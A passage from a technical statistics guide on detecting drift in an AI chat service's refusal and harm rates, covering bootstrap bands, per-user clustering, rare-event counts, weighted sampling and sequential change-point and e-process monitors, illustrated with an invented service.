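This rate is little help in choosing a block length. If we ignore the unknown constant, the same data give a block of about 6 days when treated as 182 daily rates, about 16 hours as 4,368 hourly rates, and 37 requests, or three hours of traffic, as 52,000 individual scores. The constant has to account for these differences, and it depends on how strong the dependence is in the chosen time unit. Six days and 16 hours are also shorter than the weekly and daily cycles in most traffic, so a block would contain only part of a cycle.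 With daily data, 7 or 14 days is a more sensible choice.

### Choosing the block length from the data

Ding and Zhou choose the length with the minimum-volatility rule:

1. List candidate lengths, for example every length from 1 to 20 days.
2. For each length, compute the covariance matrix that the block sums imply.
3. For each candidate, measure how much this matrix varies among the candidate and its three nearest neighbours on each side.
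4. Choose the candidate with the least variation.

The estimate should grow as longer blocks capture more of the covariances, level off once they have captured most of them, and become erratic when few blocks remain. The rule needs no model of the dependence, but with half a year of data the level stretch may be short or absent. Because the 40 slices share multipliers, they also need the same block length, so the team should apply the rule to all of them together.

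The choice of residuals matters as much as the block length. A smoother with a bandwidth of 0.1 averages over 36 days, so it partly follows any run of high days that lasts a week or two, and the residuals around the smoothed curve nearly cancel within a long block. For the chat service, the table shows the approximate share of the true long-run variance that block sums recover on average, away from the ends of the record. It assumes an autocorrelation of 0.5 at a lag of one day, halving with each further day.

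| Block length | Residuals around the smoothed curve | Residuals around the half-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28% | 33% |
| 3 days | 46% | 59% |
| 7 days | 48% | 77% |
| 14 days | 29% | 83% |

Residuals around the smoothed curve recover at most about half of the variance, whatever the block length. Residuals around the half-year average recover much more. If the slice drifts, however, they also contain the drift, which makes the band too wide. With 14-day blocks, a steady rise from 3% to 4% would widen it by roughly a fifth. The extra width reduces power somewhat but causes no false alarms, and subtracting a fitted straight line instead of the average avoids most of it.

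Even the best entry in the table, 83% of the variance, leaves the band too narrow. The critical value of 4.02 then acts like 3.66, and the chance of a false crossing somewhere in 40 independent slices is about 19% instead of 5%. The team can reduce this error by choosing the block length based on coverage, as Zhang and Cheng do. They cut the observed series into blocks, draw from these with replacement to build artificial series whose true mean is known, and keep the block length whose bands contain that mean at the rate closest to the intended one. In their simulations with an autocorrelation of 0.5, nominal 95% bands built this way contained the true mean 89% to 95% of the time.

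### Many requests from one user

Blocks of days handle news events well because everyone affected asks at about the same time. One user's requests can be spread over months, so they call for a different calculation. The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. If every user contributes $B$ scored requests, it is

$$1 + \rho\,(B-1).$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on scoring several texts by the same person, traces this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It defines $\rho$ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between people.

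With 20 scored requests per user in the smoothing window and a within-user correlation of 0.1, the factor is $1 + 0.1 \times 19 = 2.9$. The smoothed estimate is then as precise as an average of 3,000 independent requests instead of 8,700, and the half-width of the band grows to 1.25 points. At a refusal rate of 3%, a correlation of 0.1 means that users differ a lot in how often they are refused. It would arise, for example, if the model refused just under a quarter of users 12.7% of the time and never refused the rest.

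Measured correlations can be higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. These answers are grouped by prompt rather than by user, but users who resubmit the same prompt create similar groups.

The team should not multiply this factor by the one for dependence between days. If the same people return day after day, they cause part of the correlation between daily rates, and multiplying would count their effect twice.

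Random sampling reduces the effect of dependence without extra work. If the team scores a random tenth of requests, a user who sends 20 contributes two on average, and the design effect falls from 2.9 to 1.19. Scoring whole conversations or whole agent runs loses this advantage.

### How unevenly users send requests

The formula with a single $B$ is too optimistic when some users send far more requests than others. $B$ should then be the average size of the group containing a randomly chosen request, which large groups dominate. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests to a platform for AI agents. The median session had two requests and the mean was about 12, but the busiest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of all requests. These figures imply that the average size of the session containing a randomly chosen request is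 at least 80. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be at least 8.9, whereas using the mean session size would give 2.1.

Concentration by customer can be more extreme. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 of 2,412 Alibaba Cloud clients sent 90% of the requests to one model, and that 10 of 25,913 clients sent half of the requests to a reasoning model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another platform and reports that most models get most of their traffic from relatively few users.

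Such concentration limits what more data can achieve. If user $u$ sends a share $a_u$ of the requests, the variance of the average is

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\sum_u a_u^2\right),$$

and only the first term shrinks as the team scores more requests. With 29 clients sending 90% of the traffic, $\sum_u a_u^2$ is at least 0.028, as if there were at most 36 equally active clients. At a refusal rate of 3% and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error can never fall below 0.9 points, five times the figure for independent requests. A client in these data can be a whole application with many users of its own, so the true correlation may be lower.

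A count of users can hide how concentrated their conversations are. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had only one conversation. The other 5% or so therefore account for nearly half of the 4.7 million conversations. The share from repeat users is higher still in the part of WildChat that a safety team would care about most. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals, reports that in its largest sample, which is enriched for risky prompts, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses with more than one conversation in the sample. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat has unusually many heavy users and, in its later months, floods of near-identical automated prompts. This makes it a poor guide to an ordinary consumer service, though a service that sells access for use by programs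 may see similar patterns.

### Giving each user one multiplier

The bootstrap can account for users in the same way as for days. Each user $u$ gets one random multiplier $R_u$, which applies to all of that user's requests in every slice and at every time:

$$e^*_s(t) = \sum_u R_u \sum_{i \in u} w_{s,i}(t)\,\hat e_i.$$

The inner sum runs over the user's requests in slice $s$, and the smoother's weights and the residuals are now per request instead of per day. For a plain average, the variance of this simulated error equals the square of the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model evaluations. That formula takes the usual variance and adds the products of residuals for every pair of scores in the same group. The team can also resample whole users at random with replacement, keeping each user's requests together. Either way, the team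 has to store each user's daily counts of requests and refusals, not just daily totals per slice.

User multipliers don't account for the dependence that news events create between different users' requests. Day multipliers do, but they leave out the dependence between a single user's requests when that user returns after the block has ended. A cautious team can run both simulations with separate random numbers and add the two simulated errors. This counts independent noise twice, so the band is 41% wider than necessary if the requests are independent.

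Users who stay throughout can even make drift easier to detect, because their habits cancel when the team subtracts an earlier baseline from the curve. The bootstrap reproduces this cancellation if the simulated curve and baseline use the same $R_u$. *Who Gets Named* has a similar case. Every model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel in comparisons between models, and a correction for grouping would go in the wrong direction.

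All this requires knowing which requests belong together. A whole office may share one internet address, and one customer may use several accounts. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one model become active at the same time, and suggest that related accounts may have been spreading traffic to stay within platform limits. When user identifiers are missing, *RAW* groups prompts whose numerical representations are nearly identical. This catches copied and templated prompts but misses varied questions from the same person.

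### When a few accounts dominate a slice

Methods that estimate variance from groups need many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. It puts the true error rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on the normal approximation fail in small grouped samples, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better. A variance estimate from a slice with 36 effective clients is therefore doubtful, however many requests those clients send.

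Suppose one account sends 600 of a slice's 2,000 weekly requests and the model refuses 8% of them, compared with 0.86% for everyone else. The slice's refusal rate is then 3%. If the account leaves and others fill its place in the sample, the rate drops to 0.86% even though the model has not changed. That drop is larger than even the corrected half-width of 1.28 points. No bootstrap can estimate how often this happens, because the data contain only one such account.

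The better remedy is to monitor the account as its own slice, separately from the rest of the traffic. Xiang and colleagues provide some support for this, since their largest clients varied greatly in how many requests they sent, but the length of those requests and most other features stayed stable. Xiang and colleagues did not measure refusals, but if these are similarly stable, the account's curve should be nearly flat and real drift in it easy to see.

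Averaging first within each user and then across users also keeps the large account from dominating, but it changes the metric from the share of requests refused to the refusal rate a typical user experiences. If the other 1,400 requests come from 70 people, the large account's weight falls from 30% to 1.4%, and the slice's refusal rate falls from 3% to just under 1%.

As a compromise, the team can cap the number of requests it scores per user. If it scores at most one per user per week, no user counts for more than about 4.3 requests in the smoothed estimate. With a within-user correlation of 0.1, the design effect is then at most 1.33, and the band is at most 15% wider than for independent requests. The slice needs at least 2,000 active users a week to fill its sample this way. With fewer users, the team must either raise the cap or accept a wider band.

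## How accurate the bootstrap is in small samples and for rare events

Even when a team has allowed for dependence, the theorems guarantee 95% coverage only as the record grows without limit. Statisticians estimate a band's coverage on records of ordinary length by simulating thousands of them from a known curve and counting how often the band contains the whole curve.

### Coverage in simulations

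Ding and Zhou simulated series of 500 and 800 observations in which each value depends on the time and on the previous value. They ran each combination of three true functions and three kinds of mildly dependent noise 5,000 times. A band counted as a success only if it contained the true function at every time and for every previous value between −10 and 10, which is harder than containing one curve over time.

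Karmakar and colleagues simulated volatility models, in which the size of today's fluctuation depends on recent ones, with 2,000 runs per setting. They checked whether a joint band contained two or three parameter curves over the whole period. Dette and Wu simulated series in which each day's observation is a whole function, with 1,000 runs per setting. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage across the settings.

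| Simulation | Observations | Nominal 90% | Nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Zhou, sieve, one covariate | 500 or 800 | 82.6–92.8% | 92.9–96.4% |
| Ding and Zhou, kernel, one covariate | 500 or 800 | 74.6–85.3% | 88.6–92.2% |
| Ding and Zhou, sieve, two covariates | 500 or 800 | 81.3–92.0% | 91.8–97.0% |
| Ding and Zhou, kernel, two covariates | 500 or 800 | 66.8–82.3% | 82.1–92.3% |
| Karmakar and colleagues, two curves | 500 | 83.2–84.2% | 89.5–90.0% |
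| Karmakar and colleagues, two curves | 5,000 | 88.1–89.4% | 93.0–94.1% |
| Karmakar and colleagues, three curves | 500 | 79.3–85.3% | 85.4–90.3% |
| Karmakar and colleagues, three curves | 5,000 | 88.6–92.0% | 92.9–96.0% |
| Dette and Wu | 500 or 800 | 88.3–91.0% | 94.3–95.8% |

Ding and Zhou attribute the kernel bands' poor results to boundary problems in both time and the covariate. Few of their simulated covariate values come near −10 or 10, so the gap is probably smaller for a team that smooths over time alone.

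Their sieve results at the 90% and 95% levels are hard to reconcile. With one covariate and 500 observations, on average the 90% bands missed the function in 13.1% of runs and the 95% bands missed it in 5.3%. Bands narrow enough to raise the miss rate from 10% to 13% should also raise it from 5% to nearly 7%. Teams that use 95% bands should therefore not rely on the almost perfect figures reported at that level.

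Karmakar and colleagues discarded the runs in which their fitting routine failed to converge, which happened in the smaller samples. If those runs also had the worst estimates, the true coverage at 500 observations is lower than the table shows.

They also compared the bootstrap with the extreme-value formula for the critical value. With 2,000 observations and a bandwidth of 0.3, the formula's nominal 90% bands contained the three curves in 78%, 41% and 64% of runs when each curve was checked separately. The bootstrap bands contained them in 94%, 82% and 92%. The formula is meant for long records, and this one is only 3.3 bandwidths long. The formula's joint result is more puzzling. Its joint band never contained all three curves, even at a bandwidth of 0.35, where the separate bands had coverages of 95%, 89% and 94%. Those coverages mean that all three curves were inside their separate bands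 in at least 78% of runs. Slow convergence is unlikely to explain a joint coverage of zero, so there may be a mistake in the joint calculation.

Dette and Wu's bands come closest to their nominal levels, but their design is favourable in three ways:

- The true mean is a linear or quadratic function of time, and their kernel reproduces such functions exactly, so smoothing causes no bias.
- They evaluate each day's function at 23 to 29 points, which resembles a dashboard with that many slices, but one or two random series generate the noise at all of these points. Forty slices with mostly unrelated noise are a harder test.
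- Their bands leave out both ends of the period.

Luo and Wu tested a regression with two changing coefficients under harsher noise, whose autocorrelation jumped from 0.5 to −0.5 a third of the way through the record. With bandwidths chosen from the data, the joint bands still had close to nominal coverage. Bands can therefore remain accurate despite an abrupt change in the noise, as long as the curves themselves are smooth.

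### Why tests can be accurate when coverage falls short

Ding and Zhou also used their bands to test true null hypotheses. At a nominal level of 10%, the tests rejected them in 8.5% to 11.8% of runs with one covariate and in 8.9% to 11.4% with two. This accuracy seems odd, given that the bands' coverage was as low as 83%.

The explanation is that the true function changed over time in the coverage runs but had the simpler form specified by the null hypothesis in the test runs. The test of exact form rejects whenever the true function leaves the band, so its rejection rate is one minus the coverage. In the model that Ding and Zhou used for this test, the rejection rate averaged 10.4%, so coverage was 89.6%. When they added a component that varies over the period like a sine wave, coverage averaged only 86.2%, probably because the fitted functions could not quite follow the movement.

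The test for constancy has a further advantage because it checks whether the band contains an estimate made from the same data under the assumption of no change. Coverage instead depends on whether the band contains the true function. The no-change estimate and the estimate used to build the band share some of their error, which cancels when the two are compared.

This is good news for a drift monitor, because false alarms occur only where the curve is flat. However, Ding and Zhou simulated only mild dependence, so we can learn little from their results about traffic in which a few heavy users send most of the requests.

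### What half a year of data allows

The main simulations above have at least 500 time points, while the invented chat service has only 182 days. Other work suggests that even 500 can be too few. In *Time-Varying Multivariate Causal Processes* (2022), the bands' coverage for a model of two interacting series was too low at 500 observations and fairly close to the nominal level at 1,000. For a volatility model, 2,000 observations were too few and 4,000 were enough.

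*Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) includes series of 200 observations, but its bands cover correlations at different lags instead of a curve over time. When the data were independent, a nominal 90% band for ten lags contained all ten true values in 91.3% of runs, and a more robust version did so in 87.5%. Pointwise 90% intervals did so in only 38.8%. *Design-Based Inference for Time-Series GMM* (2026) found that pointwise intervals contained all the true values about half the time. In that study, even an "oracle" band, which uses information a real analyst would not have, had coverage below its nominal level.

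If the bootstrap assigns one random multiplier to each day, the small number of days limits its accuracy, even with the chat service's 52,000 scored requests per slice. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the standard error at any moment is computed from 36 days of residuals. Because days near the edges of the window get little weight, this standard error is about as reliable as one from 25 equally weighted days, and it is typically off by 14%.

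The bootstrap treats the estimated standard error as exact. If the residuals are deviations from the smoothed curve, the standardised error approximately follows Student's t distribution with 25 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. At a critical value of 4.02, this makes false crossings six to eight times as frequent and raises the chance of at least one in 40 independent slices from 5% to roughly 30%. A critical value of about 4.9 would bring that chance back to 5% but make the band 22% wider.

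Estimating the noise over a longer period than the curve has fewer drawbacks. If a slice's noise level is steady, the team can compute its standard error from the residuals of all 182 days, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 7%. Dette and Wu similarly estimate the variance with a window whose half-width is $n^{-1/7}$ of the record, or 48% for 182 days. The team could also measure the residuals from the half-year average. A stretch of high values then inflates its own standard error, which makes false alarms rarer but also hides real drift.

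For sieves, Ding and Zhou's theory limits the number of basis functions. Their bound on the error of the normal approximation includes the term

$$\frac{p^{7/4}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $p$ is the total number of functions and $n$ the number of observations. This term shrinks only if $p$ grows more slowly than $n^{2/7}$. Other conditions set a lower limit, because too few functions leave a bias. For a curve over time with two continuous derivatives, the number must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, which leaves little room below $n^{2/7}$. With a covariate, the team needs products of functions of time and functions of the covariate, and both limits can hold only if the true function has at least four derivatives in each direction.

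These limits are only a guide because, like the rate for the block length, they leave out unknown constants. With a constant of 1, $n^{2/7}$ allows 4 functions for 182 daily rates, 11 for 4,368 hourly rates and 22 for 52,000 individual requests. The limit also assumes bounded basis functions and dependence that fades quickly. In practice, the best number depends on the data. *Functional Regression with Interacting Latent Mean and Variance Processes* (2026), which resamples whole subjects much as a team might resample whole users, found that coverage depended on the sampling design and on how many components the analyst kept. In one setting, the nominal 95% bands for one coefficient had 92% coverage under one cut-off and 93% under another.

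None of these simulations used yes-or-no safety outcomes from an AI model's traffic, so the team should run its own. It can simulate 1,000 half-years with a constant refusal rate of 3%, using its real slices and distribution of requests per user, and count how many trigger an alarm. It can then add a known rise to one slice and count how often the monitor detects it.

### Why the normal approximation fails for rare harms

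Suppose the chat service also tracks a harmful type of answer that occurs once in 1,000 requests. Each slice then averages two such events a week. A smoothed estimate is as precise as an average of about 8,700 requests, which would contain 8.7 events on average. If the events are independent, their count is approximately Poisson, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, about 2.9.

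A band of 4.02 standard errors around the known rate extends up to 20.5 events, so a count of 21 or more triggers an alarm. The chance of this at any one time is 2.9 in 100,000 under the normal curve, but 27 in 100,000 under the Poisson distribution, which has a longer upper tail. False alarms from high counts are therefore about nine times as frequent as planned.

The problem gets worse if the team computes the standard error from the estimate itself, as the bootstrap in effect does. When only two events occur, the estimated standard deviation is 1.4 events and the band extends up to 7.7, which is below the true mean of 8.7. The chance of two or fewer events is 0.8%, nearly 300 times the planned figure. With 40 slices and six separate windows, the team should expect about two such false alarms per half-year, each of which would look like an improvement in safety.

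If a window contains no events, the band has zero width and lies at a rate of 0, so it excludes every positive baseline, however small. Every score in the window is 0, so the fitted curve and all the residuals are also 0. The bootstrap multiplies these residuals by random numbers, which produces only zeros.

A slice is most likely to have no events at the end of the record, where the window covers only 2.6 weeks and contains 5.2 events on average. The chance that a given slice has none there is 0.55%, and the chance that at least one of 40 slices has none is about 20%. Measuring residuals from the half-year average gives the band some width, but with daily multipliers it still extends only to 0.073% in the middle of the record, below the true rate of 0.1%.

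Common events cause much less trouble. At a refusal rate of 3%, the same 8,700 requests contain about 260 refusals. If the team computes the standard error from the known baseline, false alarms at any one time are about 1.2 times as frequent as planned, because the extra false alarms on the high side outnumber the missing ones on the low side. If it uses the estimated rate instead, false alarms are about twice as frequent as planned. For yes-or-no metrics with a known baseline, the team should therefore use the baseline's standard error, increased if necessary to account for dependence.

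### Exact counts, pooling and longer windows

The most direct remedy is to replace the normal curve with the distribution of the counts. For the chat service, this raises the alarm threshold from 21 events to 24, or 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. At the same strict error rate, it also gives a window with no events an interval from 0 to 0.12%, which contains the true rate.

Smoothing windows overlap, so the team can't look up one threshold for the whole half-year. It can instead simulate Poisson counts at the baseline rate, smooth them in the same way as the real data, and use the largest values to set the threshold. Alternatively, the team can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that it can inspect at any time. An e-process can also use exact counts.

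Exact methods are valid only if the events are independent. If a user who receives a harmful answer typically receives three, the 8.7 events come from about three users, and the Poisson calculation greatly understates the variation. Counting affected users instead of harmful answers avoids most of this problem.

Changing the scale of the band is a simpler but less exact remedy. The square root of a Poisson count has nearly the same standard deviation whatever the mean. On that scale, a band of 4.02 standard errors triggers a false alarm only if the count is zero or at least 25. *Time-dynamic inference for non-Markov transition probabilities under independent right-censoring* (2017) tested transformed bands on data that are closer to safety outcomes than those in the other simulations. It estimated the probability that a patient is in a given state of health, using 5,000 simulated datasets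 for each sample size from 50 to 200 patients. Coverage was too low for untransformed 95% bands. For transformed bands, it was too high in small samples and about right at 200 patients.

These methods add no information, so the team needs more events to detect smaller changes. It can get them by pooling slices or lengthening the window. The table compares the options for the harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. All three thresholds come from the Poisson distribution, with a target error rate of 5% across the whole dashboard.

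| Method | Expected events | Alarm threshold | Rise needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice, 4.3 weeks | 8.7 | 24 | 2.8 times |
| Five slices together, 4.3 weeks | 43 | 70 | 1.6 times in all five, or 4.1 times in one |
| One slice, 26 weeks | 52 | 78 | 1.5 times for the whole half-year |

Pooling helps if a fault affects all the pooled slices, for example after a change to the model, but dilutes a fault in only one of them. A longer window similarly dilutes a brief fault. If the rate triples for six weeks, the half-year total rises to about 76 events, just under the threshold, while the shorter window would probably catch the change. Teams can run both a pooled and a separate monitor if they divide the permitted error rate between the two monitors.

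### Scoring the riskiest requests more often

The team can also choose which requests to score. Suppose a cheap classifier reads all the traffic and flags 2% of it, and this 2% contains 80% of the harmful cases. Instead of drawing 2,000 requests at random, the team scores 440 flagged requests and 1,560 others each week. Scoring relatively more of the flagged requests would bias a plain average upwards, so each score needs a weight:

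$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{scored}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests in the slice, $y_i$ is 1 if request $i$ led to a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team scored it. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, as long as the team records every $\pi_i$ and none is zero.

With these numbers, the variance falls to about a third of its value under random sampling. The reduction depends mostly on how many harms the classifier misses. If the classifier caught 99% of harms instead of 80%, the best division of the same 2,000 scores would reduce the variance to about an eighteenth of its value under random sampling.

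The weights bring back the problem of small counts. A harmful answer among the unflagged requests counts about 14 times as much as one among the flagged requests. The smoothing window contains only 1.4 harmful unflagged answers on average, so a single extra case can move the whole estimate. Monitoring the two groups separately is safer. The flagged group has about 76 events per window, enough for a band with a threshold from the Poisson distribution. The unflagged group needs an exact count, and it is the only group where the team would see a new kind of harm the classifier does not recognise.

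## Repeating the test every week

The band's 5% error rate applies to one analysis of a completed period. If a team monitoring a live service recomputes the band every Monday from the latest 26 weeks of data, each new band adds another chance of a false alarm.

The risk of a false alarm over a year depends on how much data the weekly analyses share. If the 52 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%. In the invented chat service, however, successive analyses share 25 of their 26 weeks of data, and the smoothed value for a given date stays the same from one Monday to the next, except near the ends of the record. Over a year, the analyses cover about 72 weeks of smoothed curve per slice, compared with 21 for a single analysis. If the team compares its curves with a known baseline of 3% and uses the critical value of 4.02, the chance of a false alarm rises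 from 5% to about 16%, according to the crossing formula given earlier. If the team also reads the provisional estimate for the latest moment each week, the 2,080 extra readings can raise that chance by up to 12 percentage points.

### Splitting the 5% over the year

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted 5% error rate equally among the 52 analyses, giving each 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. This is valid no matter how the analyses are related. For 40 independent slices, the critical value rises from 4.02 to about 4.91, and the half-width grows by 22%, from 0.74 to 0.90 percentage points.

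The team then has to use the bootstrap to estimate a percentile much more extreme than the 95th. Only about ten of 10,000 simulated maxima exceed it, so the error rate of each analysis is uncertain by about a third. To match the precision that 10,000 draws give for the 95th percentile, the team would need about 500,000 draws every week.

More draws do not help if the normal approximation is inaccurate that far into the tail. If the standard error is estimated from the equivalent of 25 days of residuals, false crossings at a critical value of 4.91 are about 50 times as frequent as planned, a far larger discrepancy than at 4.02. Each weekly analysis would then have a false-alarm probability of about 5%, the same as if the team had not split the allowed error across weeks.

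The team must also decide in advance when to stop. It can avoid this by giving week $j$ a share of $1/(j(j+1))$ of the 5%, because these shares never total more than one, however long monitoring continues. But the share for week 52 is so small that the critical value reaches about 5.7.

Equal splitting makes the band wider than necessary because it treats 52 overlapping analyses as if they shared no data. If the team planned the whole year as one analysis, a critical value of about 4.31 would cover all 72 weeks of smoothed curve, and the band would be only 7% wider than the original. But the bootstrap needs residuals, and on the first Monday the coming year's residuals don't exist, so the team has to assume that the noise will resemble that of an earlier, stable period.

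### Boundaries fixed before monitoring starts

Chu, Stinchcombe and White built a general method on this assumption in 1996. The team first collects $m$ observations from a period in which it believes nothing changed. It then compares each new observation with the average of this training period and raises an alarm when the accumulated difference crosses a boundary. For daily refusal rates $Y_i$, a common version raises an alarm on day $k$ of monitoring if

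$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(Y_{m+i}-\bar Y_m\big)\right| > c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt m\left(1+\frac km\right),$$

where $\bar Y_m$ is the training average and $\hat\sigma$ is the square root of the long-run variance, estimated from the training data. The boundary rises with $k$ because chance deviations accumulate, and so does the error in the training average, which enters the sum once a day. The method therefore accounts for an estimated baseline, which a band around the curve alone does not.

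Suppose the chat service trains on 182 days and monitors for the next 52 weeks. With 40 independent slices, $c$ is about 2.79. If days are independent, $\hat\sigma$ is about 1.0 percentage point, so the boundary starts at 38 point-days and triples by the end of the year. A refusal rate that rises from 3% to 4% on the first day of monitoring adds one point-day per day and typically crosses the boundary after 48 days. If the same rise comes half a year later, crossing takes about 96 days, because the boundary is higher by then and the days before the rise have added nothing to the sum.

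Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series*, reduce this delay by considering every possible date for the change. On each day they compare the average since that date with the average of everything before it, and keep the largest weighted difference. To monitor many series at once, they take the maximum over the series. The threshold comes from a bootstrap:

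1. Estimate the long-run correlations between the series from the training data.
2. Draw a normal random vector with these correlations for every day of the training and monitoring periods.
3. Compute the largest value that the monitoring statistic reaches on this artificial record.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile.

The team sets the threshold only once, before monitoring begins, so a later change cannot distort it. However, as Gösmann and colleagues acknowledge, the training period may be too short to give a reliable threshold.

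In their simulations with 200 series and 200 training observations, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% ranged from 4.1% to 8.1% across four kinds of noise. That number of series is close to a dashboard with five metrics on 40 slices. With only 100 training observations, the rate ranged from 7.0% to 13.1%. They recommend the bootstrap over an extreme-value formula for small samples, but the improvement was slight. With 500 observations and 200 series, the formula was closer to the target, at 2.8% to 4.5% compared with 6.4% to 9.8% for the bootstrap. To save computing time, they drew independent normal numbers instead of estimating the correlations, so these simulations do not fully test the procedure above.

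Gösmann and colleagues also monitored a century of daily flows in the river Chemnitz in Germany, treating each day of the year as a separate series. The method signalled a change for 10 July after a single extreme value, which they link to a flood in the summer of 1954, so a boundary crossing doesn't prove that the new level will last.

Their monitor has an end date. *Online Change-Point Monitoring for Object-valued Time Series* (2026) notes that open-ended monitoring removes the need to choose one in advance, but requires a boundary that rises over time in a suitable way. In the chat service, raising $c$ from 2.79 to 3.41 keeps the simple boundary above valid forever. A rise from 3% to 4% on the first day then takes about 62 days to detect instead of 48. *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (2019) compared several detectors with and without an end date and found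 very similar results.

*Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-ended version for many series. This version gives more weight to short recent stretches, so it reacts faster to late changes. With 100 training observations and between 100 and 1,600 series, its false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 5.1% at a nominal 5%. In another simulation, one of 100 series jumped by two standard deviations three-quarters of the way through a monitoring period of 400 observations. The average delay was 29 observations, compared with 63 for the method of Gösmann and colleagues. The older method did slightly better when half of the series changed by a small amount midway through monitoring.

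Bastian and colleagues' method also identifies which series changed. In large samples, the probability of ever naming an unchanged series is at most 5%, even if others have changed. Most of their theory assumes that observations are independent over time, though they prove a related approximation for weakly dependent data.

They tested the method on air pollution at Californian monitoring stations, where wildfire smoke arrives and then clears. At three stations in 2018, it detected a summer spike that the older method missed, and the older method raised its first alarm only after another spike in winter. A fault that engineers repair within two weeks would cause a similar temporary change in a safety metric.

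### Evidence that a team can check at any time

An e-process removes the need for a schedule of analyses. It is a running measure of the evidence against "no drift". The measure is never negative, and if nothing has drifted, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the team chooses to stop. Without drift, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would give an expected value above 1. A team that raises an alarm at 20 keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even if it checks every hour instead of every week. Xie considers such methods a natural fit for language models, whose users and operators repeatedly check results and act on them.

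For the chat service, the team can compare the baseline refusal rate of 3% with a rate of 4% that it wants to detect. Each refused request multiplies the evidence by 0.04/0.03, and each answered request multiplies it by 0.96/0.97. At a true rate of 3%, the expected factor per request is

$$0.03\times\frac{0.04}{0.03} + 0.97\times\frac{0.96}{0.97} = 0.04+0.96 = 1.$$

A week with 80 refusals among 2,000 requests multiplies the evidence by about 22.6, and a week with the expected 60 multiplies it by about 0.058. With 40 slices, the threshold is 40/0.05, or 800. If a slice has 80 refusals every week from the start, its evidence crosses the threshold in the third week.

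This simple version is almost useless for late changes. After 26 ordinary weeks the evidence has shrunk to about $10^{-32}$, and it would take another 24 weeks with 80 refusals each just to bring it back to 1. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, use e-detectors, which start a new product at every time step. If $L_t$ is the factor for week $t$, two common forms are

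$$M_t = (M_{t-1}+1)\,L_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},1)\,L_t.$$

The first, called Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the evidence for all possible starting dates. The second, called CUSUM, keeps only the largest product.

Because an e-detector gets a new start each week, its expected value can grow, but it never exceeds the expected number of weeks of monitoring. If the team monitors for at most 52 weeks, the probability that one slice falsely reaches a threshold $h$ is at most $52/h$. Setting $h = 40 \times 52/0.05 = 41{,}600$ keeps the total probability of a false alarm across 40 slices to at most 5%. After a quiet half-year, the first form is about 0.06. Four weeks with 80 refusals each raise it to 24, 565, about 12,800 and about 289,000, so the alarm comes in the fourth week no matter when the rise begins. To detect falls as well, the team needs a second detector for each slice.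 This doubles the threshold, but the alarm for this rise still comes in the fourth week.

### How the methods compare

The table shows how long each monitor typically takes to raise an alarm for one slice of the chat service. Each monitor has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across 40 slices over a year, and requests are independent. The band and the e-detector treat the 3% baseline as known, while the boundary method estimates it from 182 days of training data.

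| Monitor | Sudden rise from 3% to 4% after 26 quiet weeks | Steady rise from 3% to 4% over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed band, critical value 4.31 | 4 weeks after the rise | Week 44 |
| Simple boundary | 14 weeks after the rise | Week 37 |
| E-detector tuned to 4% | 4 weeks after the rise | Week 39 |

The boundary method works best against slow drift because it adds up small deviations over many months. The smoothed band uses only data within 2.6 weeks of the moment it estimates, and it must also wait until the smoothing window is complete. The e-detector is slow to detect small changes because its evidence tends to grow only while the refusal rate is above about 3.48%, roughly halfway between the two rates it compares. A lasting rise to 3.4% triggers it only through a chance run of high weeks, which takes a year or more on average. The team can cover smaller changes by averaging several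 e-detectors tuned to different rates, since their average is also an e-detector.

E-processes and e-detectors need no normal approximation, which makes them suitable for harms that occur only twice a week. But they are much more sensitive to dependence than a bootstrap band, which can estimate the dependence from the residuals and adapt to it. The calculation above is valid only if, in every slice, the probability of a refusal never exceeds 3% given everything the team has already seen. Returning users break this condition, because their earlier refusals help to predict later ones. If dependence triples the variance of the weekly count, the expected weekly factor under no drift is more than 100 instead of 1, and false alarms become routine.

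One defence is to ignore how far each observation is from its baseline. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas multiplied the evidence by 1.5 when an observation was above its baseline and by 0.5 when it was below. Applied to daily refusal rates, this rule would limit the damage from a user who sends 50 similar requests in one day. It would also take about eight weeks to detect a rise to 4%, instead of four. The rule still requires that a high rate today does not make a high rate tomorrow more likely.

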